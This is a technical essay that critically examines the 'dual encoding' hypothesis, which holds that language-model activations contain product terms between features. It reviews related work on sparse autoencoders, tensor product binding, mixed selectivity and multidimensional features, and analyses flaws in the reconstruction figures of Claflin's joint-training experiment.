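Measuring them separately is harder, because some features rarely or never occur alone. Suppose "hearth" never occurs without "fire". Then we have no activation for "hearth" alone, and comparing "fire and hearth" with "fire" gives only the sum $w_{\text{hearth}} + u$. Any split of that sum into a direction $w_{\text{hearth}}$ and an interaction $u$ fits the data equally well. The pairs that occur together most reliably are therefore poor places to look for an interaction, even though they supply the most examples of the combination.

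### Features that exist to be combined

Claflin also predicts that features will specialise if the architecture has separate routes for the two kinds of information, with some features mainly serving identity and others mainly integration. He looks for this division in his joint-training experiment.

Collecting every term that contains $f_i$ shows what such a feature would look like. Its whole contribution to the activation is

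$$f_i\Big(w_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,u_{ij}\Big)$$

An integration feature would have a short direction $w_i$ of its own and large vectors $u_{ij}$ with its partners. The word "very" may be an example, since it means little alone but strengthens words like "happy" or "sad" when it accompanies them. Removing such a feature from the activation should change almost nothing when it has no partner, but when it has one, the change should be large and its direction should depend on which partner is present.

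The additive view predicts instead that removing a feature always subtracts a vector along the same direction $w_i$, whatever other features are active. If $w_i$ is very short, the feature contributes almost nothing, and it is hard to see why the network would keep it.

This prediction is about the activation at the layer where the feature is removed. Both views allow "very" to affect the output mainly in combination, since a network could store "very" as an ordinary direction and apply the strengthening in a later layer. The additive view is therefore consistent with specialisation by itself, but not with a feature whose contribution to the activation changes direction depending on which feature accompanies it.

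Product terms don't require such specialists. "Surprise" and "birthday" could both have long directions, each perfectly readable alone, and still interact.

### Polysemantic units as relations

The boldest of the three claims is that a unit that responds to seemingly unrelated concepts may be encoding a relation between them. In the preprint, Claflin suggests that polysemantic *neurons* may be computational units that encode relationships. In the conference paper, he suggests this of polysemantic *features*, a term he also uses for SAE units. The later wording makes the claim more interesting, because rotation alone can make a neuron polysemantic, while an SAE is meant to undo that.

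The dual-encoding view requires a unit that responds to "late" and "party" separately as well as together. A unit that fired only for the pair would be monosemantic, representing being fashionably late. Anything distinctive in the unit's response to the pair should also relate to what the pair means, so that clamping the unit changes how the model treats fashionable lateness but has little effect on most other uses of "late".

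The two views also differ on which concepts should share a unit, and this may be the easiest difference to check. If crowding causes the sharing, training should group features that rarely occur together, because interference does harm mainly when both features are active. If the unit encodes a relation, its concepts should occur together, as "late" and "party" do, because otherwise there is nothing to relate.

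The known examples of polysemantic neurons mostly fit the first. The kinds of text that activate Bricken and colleagues' neuron, such as HTTP requests and Korean, seldom share a passage and have no obvious joint meaning. The image neuron for cat faces and car fronts is similar. These are only a few cases, and researchers probably noticed them because they are so odd. They are also about neurons, so they bear more on the preprint's wording than on the later one. Still, they make it unlikely that relations explain polysemanticity in general. One could always propose a subtle link between HTTP requests and Korean, but without a measure of relatedness fixed in advance, no example could count against the claim.

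### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and Smolensky's answer

The question of how a network could represent combinations is much older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then known as connectionist models, were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. Both sides agreed that the mind has states that represent the world, but disagreed about whether those states have parts and a structure, as sentences do. In a passage quoted in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how those parts are combined.

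Their main evidence was the *systematicity* of thought, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Structured representations explain this because both thoughts use the same parts in different places. A network with one node per thought could have either node without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks might at most describe the machinery that runs a system of structured symbols.

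Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says that his own work began as a response to this attack. He describes a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In the string "aba", the roles are first, second and third position, and their fillers are a, b and a. Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$, which gives the tensor product $f \otimes r$. The whole structure is then the sum of its bindings:

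$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector and not the single number it was in the earlier equations.

The method handles the binding problem that Elhage and colleagues left aside. For coloured shapes, red could be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), triangle (1, 0) and square (0, 1). Each product then has four entries, one for each pairing of colour and shape.

| Scene | red × triangle | red × square | blue × triangle | blue × square |
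|---|---|---|---|---|
| red triangle and blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red square and blue triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A plain list of the concepts present is the same for both scenes, but the sums of products differ.

The product terms of the dual-encoding equation don't achieve this, although they look similar. They multiply numbers that indicate whether each concept is present anywhere in the scene. All four concepts are present in both scenes, so every product equals 1 in both, and any other function of those numbers also has the same value for both. Smolensky's method instead multiplies colour by shape for each object before adding the results. Product terms therefore don't solve the binding problem unless the features already encode which colour belongs to which shape. For example, they can represent what "surprise" and "birthday" produce together, but not who surprised whom.

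Tensor products also require many units. Binding a filler vector with $n$ entries to a role vector with $m$ entries takes $nm$ units, whereas Claflin's integration information shares the dimensions that hold identity. Smolensky notes that different structures are guaranteed to have different representations if the vectors for their constituents are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. He considers this a demanding restriction, since $n$ independent patterns need at least $n$ nodes.

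Smolensky's representation is also a sum of vectors, one for each binding. A defender of the additive view could count "red triangle" as a feature whose direction is the product of the vectors for "red" and "triangle". Smolensky's idea adds a rule for building that direction from its parts, so a new pairing gets a direction without a separate entry in a list. He designed this code and analysed its properties, which leaves open whether networks learn anything like it in training.

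Philosophers disagreed about whether Smolensky had answered the challenge. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma for network theories. A theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols is not an alternative to them. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was still generally unclear whether Smolensky's model and several others had met the challenge.

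Claflin cites neither side of this debate, but Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) connect the debate to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *PolySAE*, as background for their own SAE with product terms.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have found neurons that resemble polysemantic ones. As Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe, single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. If $a$ and $b$ are two such aspects, each 0 or 1, one can write a neuron's response as

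$$r = \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$$

When $\gamma$ is zero, the mixing is linear, and the neuron resembles one that represents two features because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. A nonzero $\gamma$ makes the mixing nonlinear, and the response then has the same form as one entry of an activation with product terms.

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* why nonlinear mixing is useful. It spreads the brain's responses over more dimensions, so that simple linear readouts can extract many different things from them. Suppose an animal has to act when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is present. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold gives the right answer in all four cases, but if a neuron supplies the product $ab$, the sum $a + b - 2ab$ does.

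This suggests why a network might learn product terms, but the benefit depends on where they move the fourth corner. In the toy example with "surprise" and "birthday", the corner stays in the plane of the two directions, and no straight line separates the texts with exactly one concept from the others. With $u$ = (−1.5, −1.5), a line could separate them. If the corner leaves the plane, a linear readout can always separate them. A real layer has other dimensions, but if it already stores more features than it has dimensions, the product term will interfere with some of them. No source discussed so far links mixed selectivity to dual encoding, and the comparison rests only on the shared form of the equations.

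Features might also be mixed for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) reports that, in the brain areas where researchers have observed such mixing, different features are almost always nonlinearly mixed to some degree. It argues that mixing helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably, whatever the task. Mixing would then be useful even for unrelated features. A language model's activations don't have the same kind of noise, so the benefit may not carry over. But product terms could exist without encoding a relation, so a product term for "late" and "party" would need separate evidence that it means "fashionable".

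## Other departures from the additive view

Dual encoding is one of several proposals that reject the rule of one direction per feature. The others keep a single code but give features a different form in it. If activations held product terms, an SAE, which can only add directions, would leave an error on texts that contain two interacting concepts, or use extra units for common pairs. Most of the other proposals also predict odd units or leftover error, so researchers can't attribute an SAE's failures to dual encoding until they have ruled out those alternatives.

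The mildest departure is to make a weaker claim about linearity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) credits Lewis Smith (2024) with separating two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. On the strong version, networks encode all concepts linearly, so directions are enough to analyse a model. On the weak version, which Smith defends, networks encode some concepts linearly. Finding a concept that is encoded non-linearly refutes the strong version but is compatible with the weak one, which a successful linear probe supports.

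If only the weak version is true, an SAE should find many good units but leave an error, or produce strange units, wherever a concept isn't linear. The weak version doesn't specify the form of this remainder, which could consist of product terms or any of the structures described in this section. It is therefore easy to accept but gives little help in choosing between the alternatives.

### Features that need several dimensions

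Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis differently. One part holds that every feature lies along a line, and the other that activations are sparse sums of features. They reject the first part and keep the second:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a short vector instead of a single number, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the feature's own small subspace.

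Two one-dimensional features also span a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or that form a mixture, which roughly means they are never active together, like breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Real activations satisfy these conditions only approximately, so in practice Engels and colleagues score how closely each candidate meets them.

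Their main example is the day of the week. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the feature is

$$f(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

which places the days around a circle. The two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

An SAE could cover this plane with a few directions, but most days would then need two active units, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It does better with seven units, one pointing at each day. Neighbouring directions are about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, and a single active unit reconstructs each day exactly. The SAE would therefore learn a family of similar, interpretable units and leave no reconstruction error.

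Engels and colleagues turned this into a search method. They grouped the decoder directions of existing SAEs by similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored the results for irreducibility. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples. There may not be many, or the interesting ones may have more than two dimensions.

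To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open language models, answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so the circle alone doesn't guarantee the skill.

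This pattern differs from the one dual encoding predicts. A token is hardly ever both Monday and Thursday, so the product of the Monday and Thursday unit values is almost always zero.

### Continuous curves or separate points

A *representation manifold* is a curve or surface in activation space along which the value of a concept changes. If the days of the week lie on such a manifold, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

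Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved activations around it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had seen smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues find that these occur only when the activation is moved in a layer close to the output.

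They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by at most about a minute. An equally large move outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside that plane. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved inwards along the line from the centre to one of the days.

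Seven separate points fit the additive view better, since each can be a feature with its own direction. But weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses.

One of their experiments bears on dual encoding, although they didn't design it for that. They took 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday and made seven versions of each, differing only in the day. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations by the same vector. Subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter within each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii.

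If the model adds a context part to a day part, a change of context shifts all the days equally, whereas multiplying the two would shift different days differently. Squaring the two figures suggests that such interactions between context and day make up about an eighth of the scatter, though Gupta and colleagues don't make this estimate. The estimate covers only the ring's plane, at the point in the model where the ring is clearest, so interactions could still exist in other dimensions or layers.

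### How a curved feature can imitate an interaction

A feature that really is continuous and curved would be much harder to tell apart from dual encoding. Suppose a network represents temperature by a number $t$ between 0 (cold) and 1 (hot), and that the activation is

$$x(t) = \big(1-t,\ \ t,\ \ t(1-t)\big)$$

An SAE with a "cold" unit along the first axis and a "hot" unit along the second gets two coordinates right. Its error is $(0, 0, t(1-t))$, which is largest for lukewarm things. But $1-t$ and $t$ are the values of the two units, so the error is exactly their product times a fixed vector:

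$$x - \hat{x} = f_{\text{cold}}\,f_{\text{hot}}\,(0,0,1)$$

An interaction component would fit this perfectly, even though there is only one feature and no concepts have combined. That fit would need to be interpreted as cautiously as the fit of a term that stands in for a conjunction feature.

A larger SAE would add units for "lukewarm" and its neighbours, and the error would shrink. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) write in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this behaviour, with SAEs covering manifolds in many fragmented units. This splitting doesn't distinguish the views, because an SAE could also add units for common pairs if dual encoding were true.

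An interaction between two units is better evidence for dual encoding if the units represent concepts that vary independently than if they represent neighbouring values on a scale. "Cold" and "hot", for example, are values of one quantity, so a text can't express both at full strength, or describe a temperature with both at zero. With "surprise" and "birthday", a text can involve either, both or neither.

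### Structure in the arrangement of directions

Jake Mendel (2024) argued that the geometry of SAE directions has structure that superposition doesn't explain. Superposition only requires that the features can be read back, which doesn't determine which of them should be neighbours. In the toy model with five features arranged as a pentagon, exchanging two equally important, independent features leaves the loss unchanged. Superposition therefore gives no reason for Tuesday to lie between Monday and Wednesday on the weekday circle, and a researcher who lists the units without the angles between them loses that order.

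Superposition can explain more of the geometry if features are correlated. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlations in the training data produce cyclic arrangements. Some of the geometry may therefore reflect which words occur together, regardless of how the network uses it. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who show that models can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle in the calculation. The intervention by Engels and colleagues is better evidence that a model uses such an arrangement, but it covers only a few cyclic concepts.

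If Mendel is right, an SAE could have clear units and almost no error, and the missing information would be in the angles between its decoder directions. This is close to Claflin's idea that overlap carries meaning. Evidence that the angles are meaningful would support that part of his view, but not product terms, because fixed angles can't encode how concepts combine in a particular text.

### Codes that use size instead of direction

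Csordás and colleagues found a code that separates items by magnitude. They trained gated recurrent networks, which update a single activation as they read each token, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. They expected to find a separate subspace for each position. Networks with 512 or more dimensions had such subspaces, and swapping one changed the intended token. This edit never worked in networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, although they still repeated 95 to 97 percent of sequences correctly.

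In the small networks, the gates that let in new input closed gradually over the sequence, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale. In a simplified example with invented numbers, token "a" has the vector (1, 0), token "b" has the vector (0, 1), and the network multiplies whichever token comes first by 1 and whichever comes second by 0.1.

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
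| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

To repeat "a, b", the network outputs the token with the largest entry, "a", and subtracts that token's contribution. That leaves (0, 0.1), so it outputs "b" next. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

They tested the idea by learning a vector for each token and a scale for each position. To change a token, they added the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old one's. This worked 83 percent of the time in networks with 48 dimensions and 87 percent in networks with 64. Without the learned dependence on position, accuracy in the 64-dimensional networks fell to 21 percent. Probes that read every position at once failed, while probes that decoded and removed one token at a time succeeded. The edit also worked about 94 percent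 of the time in networks with 1,024 dimensions, which do have a subspace for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion code.

Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis, but in the simplified version the activation is still a sum, and "b in second place" always adds the same vector, (0, 0.1). The equation $h = Wf$ still holds if two features can have parallel vectors of different lengths. Features do not each have their own direction in this code, however, and reading them requires an unusual readout.

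An SAE trained on such activations might find one clean unit per token and reconstruct well, but the order of the sequence would still be hidden in the relative sizes of the unit values. If K were too small, TopK would drop the later tokens, leaving them in the SAE error. This error would lie along directions that the SAE already has units for, and raising K would remove it. The error that dual encoding predicts is different because it comes from a product term, which can point in a new direction.

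It isn't clear how much this matters for language models. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, and the onion code suits only tasks that retrieve items in order. The researchers suggest that language models might still face similar pressure, because they must fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small activation.

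### Bilinear autoencoders and dense components

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder for features that occupy more than a line. Each of its units multiplies two weighted sums of the activation's entries:

$$z_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

If $l_j$ and $r_j$ are the same, the unit measures the activation's squared component along one direction. Adding two such units gives $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$. On the weekday circle, this sum is $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$ for every day, so one combined unit can represent "a day of the week", whereas an ordinary SAE would use seven units.

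The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all pairwise products of the activation's entries, $xx^{\top}$, instead of the activation $x$. For the 1,024-entry activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, that table has over a million entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing the table out by computing the squared error from the unit values and the overlaps between units. The method can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$, because both have the same products.

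They inspected about 50 candidate groups of units. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the groups showed some additional nonlinear structure, such as an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They judged the shapes by eye and didn't test whether the model uses them.

In follow-up work, Dooms and colleagues compared three versions of the method on the newer Qwen 3.5. Units made from several squared directions reconstructed better than units limited to one, and unrestricted units did best. This is only modest evidence for curved features, because more flexible models usually fit better.

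They also found that autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15 to 50 percent of individual units, while the subspaces those units spanned agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar. Multidimensional features could cause the same problem in ordinary SAEs. If a feature fills a plane evenly, rotating the units within the plane barely changes the reconstruction, so each training run can produce a different set of units. Dual encoding makes no prediction about this, though its product terms don't rule it out.

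These products are not the ones in the dual-encoding hypothesis. As Koromilas and colleagues point out, a bilinear autoencoder multiplies entries of the activation, while their own method multiplies the values of sparse units. The difference matters because even a purely additive activation, $x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, gives

$$xx^{\top} = f_1^2\,w_1w_1^{\top} + f_2^2\,w_2w_2^{\top} + f_1f_2\,(w_1w_2^{\top} + w_2w_1^{\top})$$

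The product $f_1f_2$ appears here only because the method squares its input. A bilinear autoencoder can therefore find pairwise structure in activations that contain no interactions.

Dooms and Gauderis found that about 2 percent of their units stayed active on a large share of inputs, despite a penalty that pushes for sparse activity. When they trained the units to be ordered by importance, these *dense* units came first. A dense feature can still have a single direction in a sum, so it conflicts only with the assumption that features are rare. A TopK SAE would have to use one of its K places on such a feature at nearly every token or leave it in the reconstruction error.

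A single interaction shouldn't be dense, because two rare features occur together even less often than either occurs alone, but the sum of many interactions might be. With 64 active units, there are 2,016 active pairs at every token, and the sum of their product terms would almost never be zero. Researchers could test whether the dense part is such a sum by checking whether its direction changes with the concepts present or stays the same across texts.

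## The joint-training experiment and its reconstruction gain

Claflin tested dual encoding by giving an SAE a second component that can multiply unit values. If activations contain product terms, the combined model should reconstruct them better. When he trained the two components together, the combined model had 41.3 percent less reconstruction error than an SAE alone. He concludes that SAEs systematically miss structure that matters for the network's behavior.

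But the second component also has a linear part, which can't represent interactions. Where Claflin measured the linear and nonlinear parts separately, the linear part accounted for most of the improvement. Whether the gain supports dual encoding therefore depends on what the linear part can do that an SAE can't.

### Correcting a trained SAE

All the experiments use activations from layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B as it processes WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in windows of 50 tokens. Each activation has 3,200 entries. Claflin started with a *sequential* pipeline. He trained the 50,000-unit TopK SAE, then used 5 million tokens to train a *neural factorization machine* (NFM), a model that predicts from single inputs and from their pairwise products. The NFM predicts the SAE error from the unit values in the SAE's code. Adding this prediction to the SAE's output gives a corrected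 reconstruction.

If $z_i$ is the value of unit $i$, the NFM's prediction of the error is

$$\hat{e} = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i + g(p)$$

The sum is the linear part. Each unit has a fixed vector $a_i$ with 3,200 entries, and the NFM adds these vectors, weighted by the unit values. The last term is the nonlinear part. A small network $g$ takes $p$, a list of 300 numbers computed from products of unit values, and turns it into a vector with 3,200 entries.

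A third stage of the pipeline trains another SAE inside the NFM to look for interpretable units. This stage does not affect the reconstruction figures.

### The formula for pairwise products

Storing a separate 3,200-entry vector for each pair of units would take about 4 trillion numbers. An NFM instead learns one short vector $v_i$ for each unit, with 300 entries in Claflin's experiment. It multiplies two units' vectors entry by entry to get the vector for that pair.

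Adding up all the pairs doesn't require listing them. For any one of the 300 entries, let $c_i$ be unit $i$'s value times its entry in $v_i$. Squaring the sum of all the $c_i$ gives

$$\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j$$

and rearranging this gives the sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i c_i^2\right]$$

With 1,024 active units there are 523,776 active pairs, but the right-hand side needs only two sums of 1,024 numbers each.

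The formula that Claflin prints differs from this one, because the factor of one half applies only to the first term:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i c_i^2$$

A small example shows that the difference matters.

| Active values of $c_i$ | Sum over pairs | Standard formula | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | ½ (25 − 13) = 6 | 12.5 − 13 = −0.5 |
| 2 alone | 0 | ½ (4 − 4) = 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

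The printed formula gives the sum over pairs minus half the sum of the units' own squares, so its output is not zero when only one unit is active. If Claflin ran this version, some of the nonlinear gain could come from single concepts whose contribution isn't proportional to their strength.

The mistake may only be a missing pair of brackets. But the same formula appears in both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference paper, and neither gives enough detail to tell which version of the formula he ran. The code he released with the paper would show which one he used.

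Even with the standard formula, the network $g$ prevents the nonlinear part from being a plain sum of pair vectors. Claflin acknowledges that this part does not separate combinations of two units from combinations of three, four or more.

### Training everything at once

In the sequential pipeline, the SAE's units are already fixed when the NFM starts to learn. Claflin then built a *joint* version, in which the encoder, the decoder and the NFM all learn together. With $D$ for the matrix of decoder directions and $A$ for the matrix of vectors $a_i$, the reconstruction is

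$$\hat{x} = \underbrace{Dz + b_{\text{pre}}}_{\text{SAE}} + \underbrace{Az + b}_{\text{linear NFM}} + \underbrace{g(p)}_{\text{nonlinear NFM}}$$

The loss is the mean squared error of this sum, with no sparsity penalty. TopK leaves 1,024 units active, about 2 percent of the total. Training again used 5 million tokens. Claflin used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and lowered the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ over 80 percent of the training steps.

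Joint training lets the encoder adjust to the NFM. A unit that contributes little through its decoder direction can still survive if it is useful to the NFM. This freedom should let units specialise in identity or integration, as Claflin predicts.

### What the error figures show

The paper gives five reconstruction errors on held-out or unspecified data, for models with different numbers of active units.

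| Model | Active units | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE from the first stage | not stated | 0.136 |
| SAE restricted to its largest unit values | 250 | 0.3672 |
| Restricted SAE with sequential NFM | 250 | 0.2811 |
| SAE used as the baseline for joint training | not stated | 0.275 |
| Joint model | 1,024 | 0.162 |

The sequential NFM lowered the error of the restricted SAE by 23.4 percent. On the training data the reduction was 23.2 percent, from 0.3813 to 0.2930, so the NFM wasn't just memorising its training examples.

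Nearly all of the correction was linear. Claflin reports a magnitude of 0.2773 for the linear part and 0.0130 for the nonlinear part, or 95.5 and 4.5 percent of their total. He describes these percentages in one place as shares of the correction's magnitude and in another as shares of the improvement, which is a different quantity. If the nonlinear share of the improvement is 4.5 percent, the nonlinear part lowered the error by about 0.004, or roughly 1 percent of the restricted SAE's error.

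If it is a share of the magnitude, the nonlinear part may have helped even less, because the squared error that a well-fitted correction removes is proportional to the square of the correction's size. If two uncorrelated corrections had typical sizes of 0.2773 and 0.0130, the smaller would account for only about 0.2 percent of the improvement.

The reduction from 0.275 to 0.162 under joint training is about 41 percent, matching the reported 41.3 percent up to rounding. Claflin doesn't divide this reduction between the linear and nonlinear parts, although two of his other figures might look like such a division.

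The linear part makes up 94 percent of the NFM by average absolute weight, and the nonlinear part 6 percent, but the two parts use their weights differently, so the sizes aren't comparable. For example, halving every short vector $v_i$ would make every product a quarter as large, and multiplying the first layer of weights in $g$ by four would restore the original output. The nonlinear part would then contribute as much as before, even though its short vectors were half the size.

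The other is the claim that the nonlinear part, with 3 percent of the parameters, achieved 16.5 percent of the total improvement. Claflin later cites this as evidence that nonlinearity contributes substantially to reconstruction. But the figure first appears among his measurements of the model's output, where the nonlinear part alone reduced KL divergence by 8.6 percent and the whole NFM reduced it by 51.9 percent. Dividing 8.6 by 51.9 gives 16.6 percent, so the 16.5 percent is probably a share of the KL improvement.

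Claflin is more cautious elsewhere in the paper. He writes that the nonlinear part's gains in both reconstruction and KL divergence largely overlap with the linear gains, and that this may mean most computation on features is "lower order".

The 41.3 percent and 23.4 percent figures also can't be compared directly. Claflin takes the larger one as evidence that integration is best learned together with identity. But the sequential NFM corrected an SAE with an error of 0.3672, while the joint model was compared with one whose error was 0.275. A fair comparison of the training methods would use the same number of active units and the same baseline for both.

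The first SAE, a plain one, has the lowest error in the table. If all five figures are on the same scale, it explains 86.4 percent of the variance and the joint model explains 83.8 percent. Claflin doesn't explain in either version of the paper why the first SAE did so much better than the later baseline. It may have trained for longer or used more active units, or the errors may be on different scales. Until we know which, we can treat the 41.3 percent only as an improvement over the later baseline, not over the best SAE in the experiment.

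### The linear part as a second decoder

In the joint model's equation, the SAE and the linear NFM both multiply the code by a matrix. If they use the same code, the two matrices collapse into one:

$$Dz + Az = (D + A)\,z$$

A plain SAE with the same encoder and the decoder $D + A$ can produce any reconstruction that the two parts produce together. The offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b$ also merge. For example, if a "birthday" unit has the decoder direction (1, 0) and the linear NFM adds (0.2, 0.3), then a plain SAE in which "birthday" has the direction (1.2, 0.3) gives the same result.

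Without its nonlinear part, the joint model is an SAE with its decoder split in two. What Claflin calls the linear *integration* component adds a fixed vector for each unit, regardless of the other units' activations, so it can't move the fourth corner of the "surprise" and "birthday" parallelogram. It can't represent anything about a combination that a decoder couldn't.

We can check this reading against the size of the model. Claflin gives a total of 496 million parameters. A linear NFM with the same dimensions as the decoder accounts for that total almost exactly, leaving out the biases:

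| Part | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 3,200 × 50,000 | 160 million |
| SAE decoder | 50,000 × 3,200 | 160 million |
| Linear NFM | 50,000 × 3,200 | 160 million |
| Short vectors $v_i$ | 50,000 × 300 | 15 million |
| Network $g$ | 300 × 300 and 300 × 3,200 | 1.05 million |
| **Total** | | **496.05 million** |

The two layers of $g$ are a guess, but they fit another of Claflin's figures. He says the nonlinear component has 1.1 million parameters, but also that it makes up 3 percent of the total, and 3 percent would be about 15 million. Both numbers can be right if the first counts only $g$ and the second also includes the short vectors.

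He also says that the integration components make up 32.3 percent of the model. That figure counts only the linear NFM (160 / 496 = 0.323), and including the nonlinear part would raise it to 35.5 percent. So the 32.3 percent of parameters that he credits with a 41.3 percent improvement are almost certainly the second decoder.

Some SAEs reuse the encoder's weights in the decoder, and a separate matrix $A$ would give them real flexibility. The parameter count implies that this SAE's encoder and decoder are already separate, because the total adds up only if the SAE has 320 million parameters.

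### If the linear part skips TopK

The argument changes if the linear NFM uses unit values from before TopK. It would then receive up to 50,000 values for each token, while the decoder would receive only the 1,024 largest. The parameter count can't rule this out, because both versions need a matrix of the same size. Claflin's equations and diagram describe the NFM as combining the SAE's features, which most naturally means the values after TopK.

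A linear part that skipped TopK would be a *dense additive bypass*, a route around the limit on active units. It could lower the error a great deal without using any interactions. Leaving out the ReLU and the biases, the encoder's scores are $W_{\text{enc}}x$, and the bypass returns

$$A\,W_{\text{enc}}\,x$$

The encoder computes 50,000 scores from only 3,200 entries. Unless its weights are degenerate, some choice of $A$ recovers the original activation exactly from the scores. Training could then set $D$ and the nonlinear part to zero and still reach zero error. The ReLU makes recovery harder, but with so many units a linear map should still come close.

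Such a model would reconstruct well because it was no longer sparse, so comparing it with an SAE limited to 1,024 active units would be unfair. The joint model's remaining error of 0.162 is some evidence that it had no such bypass, or at least not a well-trained one.

In the sequential pipeline, the SAE is fixed, so a bypass could only correct its errors. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that a linear function of the activation can predict only about half of SAE error. Half would be more than twice Claflin's sequential gain of 23.4 percent. The fraction may differ for his SAE, but his gain wouldn't be surprising for a dense linear correction with no product terms.

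### A linear gain on frozen codes

If the sequential NFM used the same code as the decoder, the large improvement from its linear part is puzzling at first. SAE training had already fitted the decoder directions to minimise the squared error, and the linear NFM can only change those directions.

Suppose the codes are fixed and $e$ is the SAE error. Adding a linear correction $Az$ changes the mean squared error to

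$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e - Az \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[e \cdot Az] + \mathbb{E}\lVert Az \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over activations. The last term is never negative, so the correction can help only if the middle term is large enough to outweigh it.

For the best possible decoder, the middle term is zero. Such a decoder satisfies the least-squares condition

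$$\mathbb{E}[e\,z_i] = 0 \quad \text{for every unit } i$$

This means that the errors, weighted by any one unit's value, average to zero. If they didn't, moving that unit's decoder direction slightly towards the weighted average would lower the error, and the decoder wouldn't have been the best one. Since $Az$ is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one unit's value, $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot Az]$ is zero for every $A$.

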